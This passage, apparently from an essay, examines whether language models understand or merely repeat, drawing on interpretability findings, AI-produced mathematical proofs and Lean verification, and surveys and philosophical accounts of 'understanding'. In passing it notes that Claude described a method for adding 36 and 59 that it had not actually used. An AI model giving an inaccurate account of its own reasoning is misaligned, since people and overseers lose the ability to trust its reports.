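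The mixture also means that we can't assign a label by counting right and wrong answers. Queloz and Beckmann mention models that failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed the reliable ones they also contained. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Conversely, GPT-2 learned to sort film reviews reliably into favourable and unfavourable ones, but partly by using the actors' names. Replacing a name with one from the opposite kind of review often reversed the classification.

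People also mix recall with calculation. Most of us remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8, and nobody concludes that we only partly understand multiplication. So a single stored answer or heuristic doesn't disprove understanding. But someone who understands multiplication can usually also explain how she got an answer and notice when a result is far too small, so "understands" is a convenient word for all these abilities together. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that we can't assume a language model has all of them without checking.

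### A calculator inside a language model

Finding a general procedure inside a model is good evidence against parroting. Concluding that the model understands addition takes a further argument, though people often treat the procedure as evidence of that too. A pocket calculator also contains a general procedure for adding, a more reliable one than Llama's, and few people think it understands arithmetic. If having such a procedure doesn't show that the calculator understands, it doesn't show that Llama does. The unusual design of Llama's procedure doesn't change this, since we wouldn't say a calculator understood arithmetic just because it added with circles instead of columns.

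A critic who responds to the 28 neurons by saying that Llama merely has a calculator inside it can't also claim that Llama parrots the same sums. She can still deny that the model understands, but she needs a reason other than repetition.

A defender of understanding could argue that Llama does more than add. When we use a calculator to find the month eight months after June, we have to recognise that the question calls for addition, enter 6 for June, and interpret 14 as February. Llama does all of this itself, starting from an English sentence, and it uses the same neurons for weekdays and hours. That gives it a somewhat stronger claim to understanding than a pocket calculator, which, as Rapaport complained, can't set its own problems or interpret its results.

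But these parts also work badly. The question about the pregnant woman requires the same sum as the plain question, yet Llama usually gets it wrong. Interpreting the result tests whether someone grasps the reason for a rule, as carrying at sixty does when adding minutes. Anyone who sees that 14 means February because the year starts again after twelve months can also see that 30 means June. Llama often has the right total at that stage but still names the wrong month.

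## Discoveries, disputes and tools in real use

Nobody can yet trace how the strongest models work the way researchers traced Llama's addition, but people now give those models problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. If no solution existed before, a model that produces a correct one can't have copied it whole. But a pocket calculator's answer can be new too, so novelty alone doesn't show understanding. We need to know first whether the answer was new, and then how the system found it.

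### Solutions that already existed

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's objection that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's search was useful because it found papers Bloom had missed, in which other people had already solved the problems.

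Other cases are less clear. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom take up the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that such cases lie on a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques in a way that can count as real research. They add that a solution is often hard to place on this spectrum, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

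The word "parroting" is hard to apply here because it covers light recombination as well as repetition. If every combination of known techniques counted as parroting, so would much of published mathematics. Only someone who knows the literature well can judge whether a combination is light, and that may take weeks.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, which the research institute Epoch AI released in September 2026, avoids the simplest kind of copying by using 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures he considered difficult and important. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help, and had to prove or disprove it in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

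With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more. One was a 1931 problem, the first on Bloom's list. There are 16 ways to choose some, all or none of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each gives a different total. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, although the largest is only 7. Erdős asked whether, for n positive whole numbers with this property, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. The proof doesn't show how many numbers such a set needs.

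Astra also proved a conjecture of Erdős and Vera Sós from 1962. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points (where k is at most n). Suppose the graph has m lines. Put its points in some order and count the lines at the first point. Then do the same for every possible order and add up the counts. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and each line has two ends, so the total is

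2m × (n − 1)!

Astra's proof then builds up the tree step by step to show that if some tree is missing, this total can't exceed (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both sides by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the graph has at most (k − 2)n/2 lines. Bloom, who wrote the summary, calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

These results are much better evidence against parroting than a correct answer to a new sum would be. A calculator's designers knew a procedure that was certain to give the answer, but nobody had one for these problems that would finish in a reasonable time. A simple program that wrote out every possible string of symbols and checked whether each was a proof would be as impractical as Block's machine that stores every conversation, because 50 symbols can form about 10^340 strings of just 200 characters. Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours, so it must have been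 good at choosing which steps to try.

In four attempts at a problem about prime factors, Astra produced what seem to be three different arguments, which would be surprising if it had been retrieving one overlooked solution. Like Astra, AlphaZero is very good at choosing what to try, but it can't explain its moves. Astra at least produces an argument that people can study, and in the case of the trees, they can see from it why the conjecture is true.

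The 66 failures in the main run are harder to interpret, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while putting it into code. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an earlier AI-generated proof about distances between points took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in checkable form, mainly because the code had to derive a deep result that the English version could cite.

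### How a program certifies a proof it doesn't understand

The code in question is usually Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Suppose we want to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof has four steps:

1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1), which we can confirm by multiplying out.
2. (x − 1)² is never negative, because it is a square.
3. x + 1 is not negative, because x is at least −1.
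4. The product of two numbers that aren't negative isn't negative either.

In Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by a rule or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel compares the form of each step with the form the rule requires. If somebody had written (x − 1)(x + 1)² in the first step, the check would fail, because that expands to x³ + x² − x − 1.

The kernel is as mechanical as the adder. It would accept the same proof if we replaced every name in it with a meaningless label, and it doesn't use the idea of a curve that stays above a line. Like the adder, it is reliable because each small step is correct. Somebody or something else has to find the proof and supply the steps.

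The kernel also doesn't check whether the statement is the one people care about. Epoch AI therefore uses a second program, Comparator, which compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy and rejects proofs that rest on unproved assumptions. A person still has to check that the trusted copy matches what Erdős meant. Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI system had translated for the benchmark.

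Certifying a theorem also doesn't certify an accompanying proof in English. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a proof of the statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 that contained the wrong factors, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, which certified the theorem, but the English proof was still wrong. ChatGPT hadn't done what they asked, but it also hadn't copied the mistake, as a system that only transcribed would have.

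### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some result on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

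According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For these, the main remaining doubt is whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues said that nobody had confirmed this four days after the release. People have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

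The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had spoiled a construction that two of them took from the third, and it revised fourteen others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expected some of the proofs not checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

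Some of the results have held up better. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release.

A sign error is weak evidence about whether the model understands mathematics, since mathematicians make them too. It is more revealing that the error went unnoticed in one manuscript and then spread to two more. When a model works with Lean, the kernel rejects false steps and the model can try again, so the checker provides part of the ability to notice mistakes. The manuscripts without Lean proofs show the model's output without that help, and their quality is uneven. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

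OpenAI has not published the problems on which the model failed, and Sutherland thinks it should. Successes can refute the claim that a model only repeats, but we would also need the failures to judge how far its abilities extend.

### Correct proofs that nobody has understood

Some recent proofs have so far shown that a result is true without showing people why, which a proof is also supposed to do. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, with a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. In one place, the estimate claimed in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the one proved in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean proof uses a different argument to reach a different estimate.

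They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Still, anyone who reads the paper to learn why the certified proof works may find a different argument. Similarly, when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a correct method that it hadn't used. But OpenAI's paper and Lean code are both outputs, so mathematicians can compare them without looking inside the model.

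In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said no human yet fully understands the proof.

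A calculator's engineers understood its method, but no person yet understands parts of this proof. That doesn't mean Claude must understand them, because a long search guided by good heuristics might produce a proof without anyone understanding it. People also contributed a good deal. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the result in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because the proof rests on structures that people built. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays her remarks from the Financial Times.

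A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, released by OpenAI in October, removed some technical difficulties from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work. But according to 72news.ru, he told a newspaper that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof even now, and it had not yet been checked. He can use the result much as a shopkeeper uses a calculator's total, though the shopkeeper has better reason to trust the total.

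### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had shared its own findings about the system with Claude. If so, Claude may already have had access to the discovery, even if it was new to the scientific literature.

Experiments can show whether the enzymes work as Anthropic says, but not where the idea came from. In a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes solution, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The Lean certificate can't settle that either, because it shows only that the proof is valid.

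The most useful evidence about the enzymes would be dated records of what the group typed and what Claude wrote. These could show whether the group had already stated the central idea or had only supplied observations from which somebody still had to infer it. Anthropic would also have to say whether those conversations could have reached the model that made the discovery, through training or otherwise. If so, researchers could give the same task to a version of the model that never had access to them. If that version reached the same conclusion from published data, repetition would be a poor explanation. If it failed repeatedly while the original succeeded, the discovery probably depended on the group's findings.

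Even then, the claim that Claude only repeated it might be too strong. A student whose supervisor tells her about an odd measurement may be the first to see what it means. We would want to know whether Claude predicted anything the group had not found, and whether experiments confirmed it.

### Doing the work and judging the result

Solving a problem someone else has chosen is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished machine learning work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

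This pattern is plausible, although two cases can't show how often it occurs, and an author may judge someone else's answer to her own question harshly. An agent can check whether its program works by running it and whether a proof is valid by using Lean, but it has no similar test for whether an experiment answers the question that prompted it.

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work, working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. Unlike a pocket calculator, a language model may be able to set its own problems. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the questions its manuscripts answer, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't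 respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. Even if the mathematicians are right, it remains unclear whether the questions were worth asking.

### When a model uses a calculator

Many systems now combine a language model with other programs. In Epoch AI's tests, the model could run Python, use a computer algebra system, check its work in Lean, delegate tasks to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. But on another set of open conjectures, about sequences of whole numbers, a basic agent with minimal tools did at least as well as agents with the library of papers or the more elaborate set-up.

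In a simpler case, a doctor asks a model for the dose of a drug at 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, for a patient whose record gives her weight as 150. The model sends 2.5 × 150 to a calculator, gets 375 and reports a dose of 375 milligrams. But the recorded weight was in pounds, so the patient weighs about 68 kilograms and should get 170 milligrams. The mistake was the model's, because it chose the calculation, which the calculator carried out correctly.

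Now suppose the model converts the weight correctly but a faulty calculator returns 1,700. Someone who understood the problem would probably notice that this is far too much. If the model passes the figure on, it was relying on the calculator as Jones relied on his grandmasters. If it recalculates, it has some grasp of what the answer should look like.

So if any part of this system understands the problem, it is presumably the part that decides what to calculate and how to interpret the result. With another brand of calculator, the system would make the same mistakes about pounds. Someone who accepts the systems reply to Searle could credit the understanding to the model and the calculator together, but the calculator's share would be small. Similarly, we credit a pharmacist who uses a calculator with understanding the prescription, even if she could not have done the multiplication in her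 head.

Converting pounds isn't much of a test, though. An ordinary online form can include a field for the unit and convert the weight, because its designer knew some people would enter pounds, and nobody thinks the form understands doses. A better test is a complication nobody prepared for, such as a note in the record that the patient had a leg in a plaster cast when the nurse weighed her. The form would use the recorded weight. A model that asked how heavy the cast was would be doing something neither the form nor the calculator can do.

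## Surveys of how people use the word "understand"

People may disagree about whether a model understood the prescription even if it asks about the plaster cast, and part of that disagreement may be about the word "understand". Surveys can show how people use the word, including whether they treat understanding as all or nothing or, like many philosophers, as a matter of degree. They can't show whether a machine understands, because even if most people said that calculators understand arithmetic, we would learn only how English speakers use the word.

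### The 2022 survey of researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that, with enough data and computing power, a generative model that learned from nothing but text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". On average, respondents had guessed that 49% would agree.

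Mitchell and Krakauer took this result as a sign of "stark divisions" in the field. They give the number of respondents as 480, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main venues. Michael and colleagues themselves summarise the result as a nearly even split over "whether language models understand language". That summary leaves out most of what made the statement easy to accept. The statement was about what some model could do, not what existing models did, and it allowed any non-trivial sense of "understand", so someone who thought every model of 2022 was a parrot could have agreed with it.

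Taken literally, people who disagreed were saying that no amount of text could give a model even a limited understanding of language. Bender and Koller hold roughly that view, but some of the 49% may have meant only that the models they knew didn't understand much. The statement didn't mention parroting, so people who disagreed with it weren't necessarily saying that models parrot.

The format of the answers also helped to divide respondents into two camps. They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to decide where they stood, so someone whose view was "depends, leaning negative" was supposed to choose "weakly disagree". The headline figure combines "agree" and "weakly agree".

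Suppose 100 researchers all expect such a model to reach the same modest level of understanding. Half think this level is just enough to count as understanding, and half think it falls just short. They would split 50-50, as they would if half expected full understanding and half expected none. The detailed answers wouldn't distinguish these cases, because someone who chooses "weakly agree" may be unsure whether the model would understand or confident that it would understand a little.

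Answers to the neighbouring questions suggest that opinions didn't divide neatly. Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or sensors, so about one respondent in six must have changed their answer because of the kind of data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure "the degree to which a model understands natural language", wording that implies understanding comes in degrees. People who thought that text-only models could understand language were also more likely to see recent progress as a step towards artificial general intelligence. But the correlation was only 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Michael and colleagues warn that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

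The survey left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought researchers should. Many complained, but only 3–5% called any of the questions about understanding ill-posed. This is weak evidence that the word has a fixed meaning, because each respondent could have had a clear but slightly different meaning in mind.

The even split also depends on who took part. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's main association. If Americans had made up 35% of respondents and each group's answers had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been roughly 45%.

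### From "understand" to "intelligent"

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on the same statement since chatbots became widespread, so the 51% reflects opinions about much weaker systems. The closest later survey, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), was about intelligence rather than understanding. Of the 303 researchers who responded between November 2024 and January 2025, only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent.

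The new question was about existing systems rather than possible ones, and the respondents came from a wider range of fields, including neuroscience, so the result doesn't mean that opinion had turned against the models since 2022. The respondents were also less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology.

Højer and colleagues again offered four answers and no middle position. They acknowledge a strong argument that intelligence lies on a spectrum, but also the objection that different kinds of cognition need not form a hierarchy. Their survey gives the objection some support, because they also asked which abilities matter for intelligence and which ones current systems lack. The table shows the percentage of respondents who selected each ability.

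| Ability | Matters for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86 | 54 |
| Reasoning | 83 | 59 |
| Adaptability | 83 | 55 |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79 | 44 |
| Problem solving | 74 | 32 |
| Embodiment | 23 | 53 |

Problem solving here means solving specific problems in a familiar domain. Of the respondents, 71% denied that the systems were intelligent and only 32% said that the systems lacked this ability, so at least 39% denied that the systems were intelligent without saying that they lacked this ability. These researchers may have thought of language models much as most people think of calculators. The figures are only suggestive, though, since somebody who didn't select an ability as lacking may have been unsure.

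The original list of abilities also included "language understanding". But Højer and colleagues had let respondents use their own notion of it, so they limited their main analysis to the ten abilities they had defined.

### When people say that somebody understands

Experiments with ordinary speakers come closer to testing whether they use "understand" in degrees. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, describe four experiments with adults in the United States. In one of them, 99 people read about Edward, a student who gradually learns why the dinosaurs died out:

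1. He hasn't heard of any connection with an asteroid.
2. He can say that an asteroid impact caused the extinction, but nothing more.
3. He can explain that debris blocked the sunlight and plants stopped growing normally, but not why other impacts didn't cause extinctions.
4. He can explain the complete mechanism.

After each stage, half the participants rated how strongly they agreed that Edward understood why the dinosaurs became extinct, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other half did the same for "knew". The average ratings rose at every stage, from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. From the second stage on, ratings were higher for "knew" than for "understood".

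At the second stage, Edward can do little more than repeat a sentence from a lecture, which is close to what people mean by parroting. Yet participants gave him more credit than they had before he heard it. They also distinguished knowing from understanding, as philosophers do in the case of the child and the faulty wiring. The results were similar in an experiment about a man who had heard that general relativity explains the oddities in Mercury's orbit but couldn't answer any further questions about it.

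The gradual rise doesn't prove that each participant thought of understanding as a matter of degree, because people with all-or-nothing standards could produce it too. If participants only ever answered 1 or 7, and a quarter of them had switched from 1 to 7 by the second stage and half by the third, the average would be 2.5 and then 4. An individual answer of 4 is also ambiguous, because it may mean that Edward half understands or that the participant can't decide. To separate these possibilities, a survey could ask how well Edward understands and offer "not at all" and "partly" as answers.

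Wilkenfeld and colleagues also wanted to know what the word is useful for. They had 65 people read about eight characters who each accidentally make an "X" appear on a computer screen. One knows almost nothing about computers, while another can explain everything down to the physics. Participants rated how well each character understood why the "X" appeared and how good a person to consult he would be.

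People's willingness to ask a character for help with a different computer problem correlated more strongly with their ratings of the character's understanding (0.74 on average) than with their ratings of the character's knowledge (0.68). The two correlations were practically equal when the question was only how to make an "X" appear. The difference was larger, 0.72 against 0.62, when the researchers asked 47 other people whether the character could fix a fault or advise somebody else on fixing it. So when we say that somebody understands, we may be marking her as a person to ask about related problems, although a correlation can't show that this is the word's purpose.

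If that is its purpose, it would help explain why people so often ask yes-or-no questions about understanding, even though it comes in degrees. A patient may think her doctor understands her illness fairly well, but she still has to decide whether to take the tablets. Anyone who consults a chatbot likewise has to decide whether to act on its answer.

All the characters in these experiments were people. The participants seem to have judged Edward by the depth of his explanations. Somebody who judges a chatbot the same way may expect too much of it, because language models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

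### Calculators, brains and search engines

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They didn't ask about understanding. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 people in twelve monthly samples and obtained 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers combined the groups into twenty categories.

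The most common categories of comparison were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). One participant compared AI to "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet". Others chose a librarian who can recite from every book on the shelves, a child, a copy machine or a fairy godmother. One described a computer that predicts the next word and "has no understanding".

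When people could answer in their own words, most didn't choose a metaphor that clearly means "parrot" or "mind". The category closest to parroting is probably the mirror, which covers imitation and accounts for 4% of the answers. But the question encouraged variety, and the number of categories depends partly on how the researchers combined the groups. A metaphor also doesn't have to express a view about understanding. The participant who mentioned a calculator added that it needs input and that its output may be in the wrong format, which is a remark about using it. The tool category also includes engines, hammers and Swiss Army knives, so we can't tell how many people thought of calculators.

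Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers, search engines and mirrors became rarer. These changes are poor evidence that more people thought AI understood things. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model assigned a higher probability to "he" or "she" than to "it" as the subject. "AI is a teacher" counts because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher", and "AI is a thief" counts for the same reason.

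The average competence expressed in the metaphors fell by 8% over the same months. If people placed AI on a single scale from mindless machine to capable mind, we would expect human-likeness and competence to rise together.

### How a question can create two sides

People who are asked only whether language models understand language have to decide for themselves which system is meant and what "understand" means. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored measurements and gets 83% of a test right, while the other uses Newton's laws but ignores air resistance and gets 76% right.

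A scientist who treats understanding as an ability could say that the first program understands falling objects better, while one who looks for an internal model could say the second does. They would give opposite answers in a survey, even though neither would dispute the other's predictions about the programs.

Researchers and the public may also interpret the question differently. A standard set of NLP tests is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, so a researcher who reports progress in language understanding may mean only that scores went up, while a newspaper reader may take the report as a claim about a mind. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) points out that it seems reasonable to say a person must understand in order to predict, but that not all researchers accept the same statement about a language model.

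Grammar may add to the problem. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that sentences like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourage readers to think of ChatGPT as an intentional speaker. They suspect that such wording strengthens the habit of seeing the machine as a person rather than causing it. The words "could understand" in the 2022 statement may have a similar effect. Some researchers may have rejected the statement because they disliked describing a model as somebody who understands, regardless of what they thought it could do.

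A better survey would name a system and a task, then ask separately how much of the system's answer is repetition and how well the system understands what it is doing. It would include a calculator, a parrot and a pupil for comparison. If people see parroting and understanding as opposites, a high rating on one question should go with a low rating on the other. But they might rate the calculator low on both, and rate a pupil who recites a poem and can explain it high on both. None of these surveys asked both questions, so the near-even split in 2022 doesn't show that researchers saw parroting and understanding as the only two options.

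## Categories proposed between parroting and understanding

None of those surveys offered a third answer, although philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. Some of these proposals divide understanding into degrees or kinds, so that a system can have part of it. Others replace the question of whether a model understands with a different question. A useful category should separate systems that the old labels group together and help us predict where a system is likely to fail. It should also be possible for a result to show that it was the wrong category.

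### Competence without comprehension

Dennett argued that competence usually comes before comprehension. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look remarkably alike, but Gaudí had plans and reasons for them, while no termite has any idea of the mound's shape. Dennett makes a similar point about computers, which were originally people employed to calculate. They had to know some arithmetic, but Alan Turing showed how a machine could get the same results without knowing any.

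On its own, "competence without comprehension" describes a lookup table, a calculator and AlphaZero equally well, so it does little to distinguish them. But Dennett thought that comprehension consists of many competences and grows gradually, rather than being an extra ingredient that a system either has or lacks. He used the word "sorta" for partial cases. In one of his examples, a small child says that her daddy is a doctor. She may not know that doctors treat illnesses, or that someone pretending to be a doctor isn't one. On Dennett's view, she sorta believes what she says, and she comes to believe it more fully as she learns these things.

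"Sorta" works well for the child because we know roughly what she has yet to learn. It is less informative about a language model that can define a slant rhyme but fails to recognise one, because we can't predict from "sorta understands rhyme" which of the two the model will get wrong.

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, accepts that models understand parts of language, but warns against concluding from this that they understand without qualification. When we send a friend a message, we can assume that the words bring to mind roughly what they would for us, but we can't assume this about a machine. A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature, but this state is nothing like a person's idea of warmth. "Sorta understands" could mean that a system has some of what a person has, or that it has something quite different that often gives the same results.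 These two kinds of system would probably make different mistakes.

### Concepts, facts and principles

One way to make "sorta" more precise is to say which parts of understanding a system has. Beckmann and Queloz do this for language models. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what the model connects:

1. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, such as the name of a bridge, a description of it and a photograph.
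2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts in line with the facts, such as Michael Jordan with basketball, and keeps track of changes.
3. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure, as the small network did when it stopped memorising sums.

Their main example of the lowest tier is Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that responds to this bridge could represent bridges in general or famous landmarks, so the researchers who found it checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it most strongly. Another team found a feature for eyes that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye.

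A network trained on the board game Othello is a good example of a system that keeps track of changes. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read what was on each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as about 2%. When they altered that activity to match a different board, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the new board, even if no real game could have produced that board. A model that had only memorised sequences of moves could hardly have done this.

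The tiers predict different failures. A model that has learned only facts about a subject should fail on new combinations, while one that has learned the underlying principle should handle them.

A critic could reject the lowest tier, on which the other tiers depend. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that an inherent ambiguity prevents language models from tying words to definite concepts. The electronic adder is ambiguous in a simple way, because the same circuit adds or multiplies depending on how we read its numerals. The argument is less convincing for a feature that responds to both photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and its name, since few other readings would fit both. But a critic can reply that a photograph is only another input, and that nothing inside the model determines what the photograph shows.

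A pocket calculator has a compact procedure that covers countless sums, which is the mark of the highest tier. But it has no concept of apples, money or anything else that people add up, and it doesn't track any facts about them. Beckmann and Queloz designed the tiers for language models, where each may well build on the one below. The calculator suggests that the tiers are three separate kinds of understanding, and that a system can have the third without the other two.

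### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's own proposal covers neural networks in general. He says a system understands some property of a thing if it meets four conditions. The system must contain an adequate model of the thing, and the model must track the property without memorising it. Fixed links must connect the model's parts to the thing's parts, and the system must be able to use the model to derive predictions. He deliberately requires neither consciousness nor the ability to put anything into words.

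To say what counts as memorising, Freeborn compares lengths. Suppose D is a set of data, H is a hypothesis about it, and L is the number of bits needed to write something down. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D | H) is the length of whatever we still have to record once we have the hypothesis. Take the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The largest is 198, so each takes 8 bits, and the whole list takes 80,000. The rule for one column of an adder has eight rows with two output digits each, which is 16 bits. Even if we need several hundred more to describe how the columns connect, the total is far below 80,000, and nothing remains to record because the rule gives every sum. A lookup table just repeats the list and saves nothing, so it has no understanding on this account.

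Compression isn't enough, though, because a system can also compress its training data by relying on a cue that works only in that data. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness. A system's answer should stay the same when we change an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the pencils in a question about their price. On this account, a system understands better the more it compresses and the more kinds of irrelevant change leave its answers the same.

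His fractured understanding hypothesis is that neural networks often have real understanding, but in patches. It can be fractured in five ways:

- The network works with internal quantities that don't match the natural ones, such as the shape of an orbit.
- It has many local rules instead of a few general principles.
- A small change in the input can move it from one local rule to another, so that it suddenly fails.
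- It relies on regularities that hold only in its training data.
- It mixes several factors together, so it can't reuse them separately.

Freeborn also explains why a patchwork of rules should be common. Training rewards a network for making few errors, and once a patchwork achieves that, there is little pressure on the network to reorganise. In the modular addition example, the researchers also penalised large parameters, which pushes a network towards simpler solutions. Without this penalty, the network goes on memorising indefinitely. Others can test this prediction on new tasks by training the same network with and without such pressure.

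Freeborn uses planetary orbits to illustrate why the right quantities matter. One network learned to predict a planet's position in the sky directly from the time, and picked up the repeating pattern without forming a general model of the orbit. Another had to express its predictions in terms of quantities such as how elongated the orbit is, and did better. But Freeborn had chosen those quantities himself, so he leaves open how much of the understanding belonged to the network. The same question arises for the calculator, whose engineers chose the binary columns.

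The calculator seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions for understanding sums. Anyone who thinks that calculators understand nothing will conclude that the conditions are too weak. Freeborn can answer that he is proposing a technical sense of "understanding", not analysing the ordinary one. He leaves language models for later work because they raise two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a model understands language, and the other is whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world.

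Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests something whole has broken. In their view, a system with many partial mechanisms isn't necessarily defective, since one mechanism can make up for another's weakness. Freeborn concedes that people's everyday understanding, for example of how to catch a ball, is probably piecemeal too. He is comparing networks with an ideal of scientific understanding that most people usually fall short of. The hypothesis is therefore more useful as a list of likely failures than as a way to tell machines from people.

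### A sound mechanism that controls the answer

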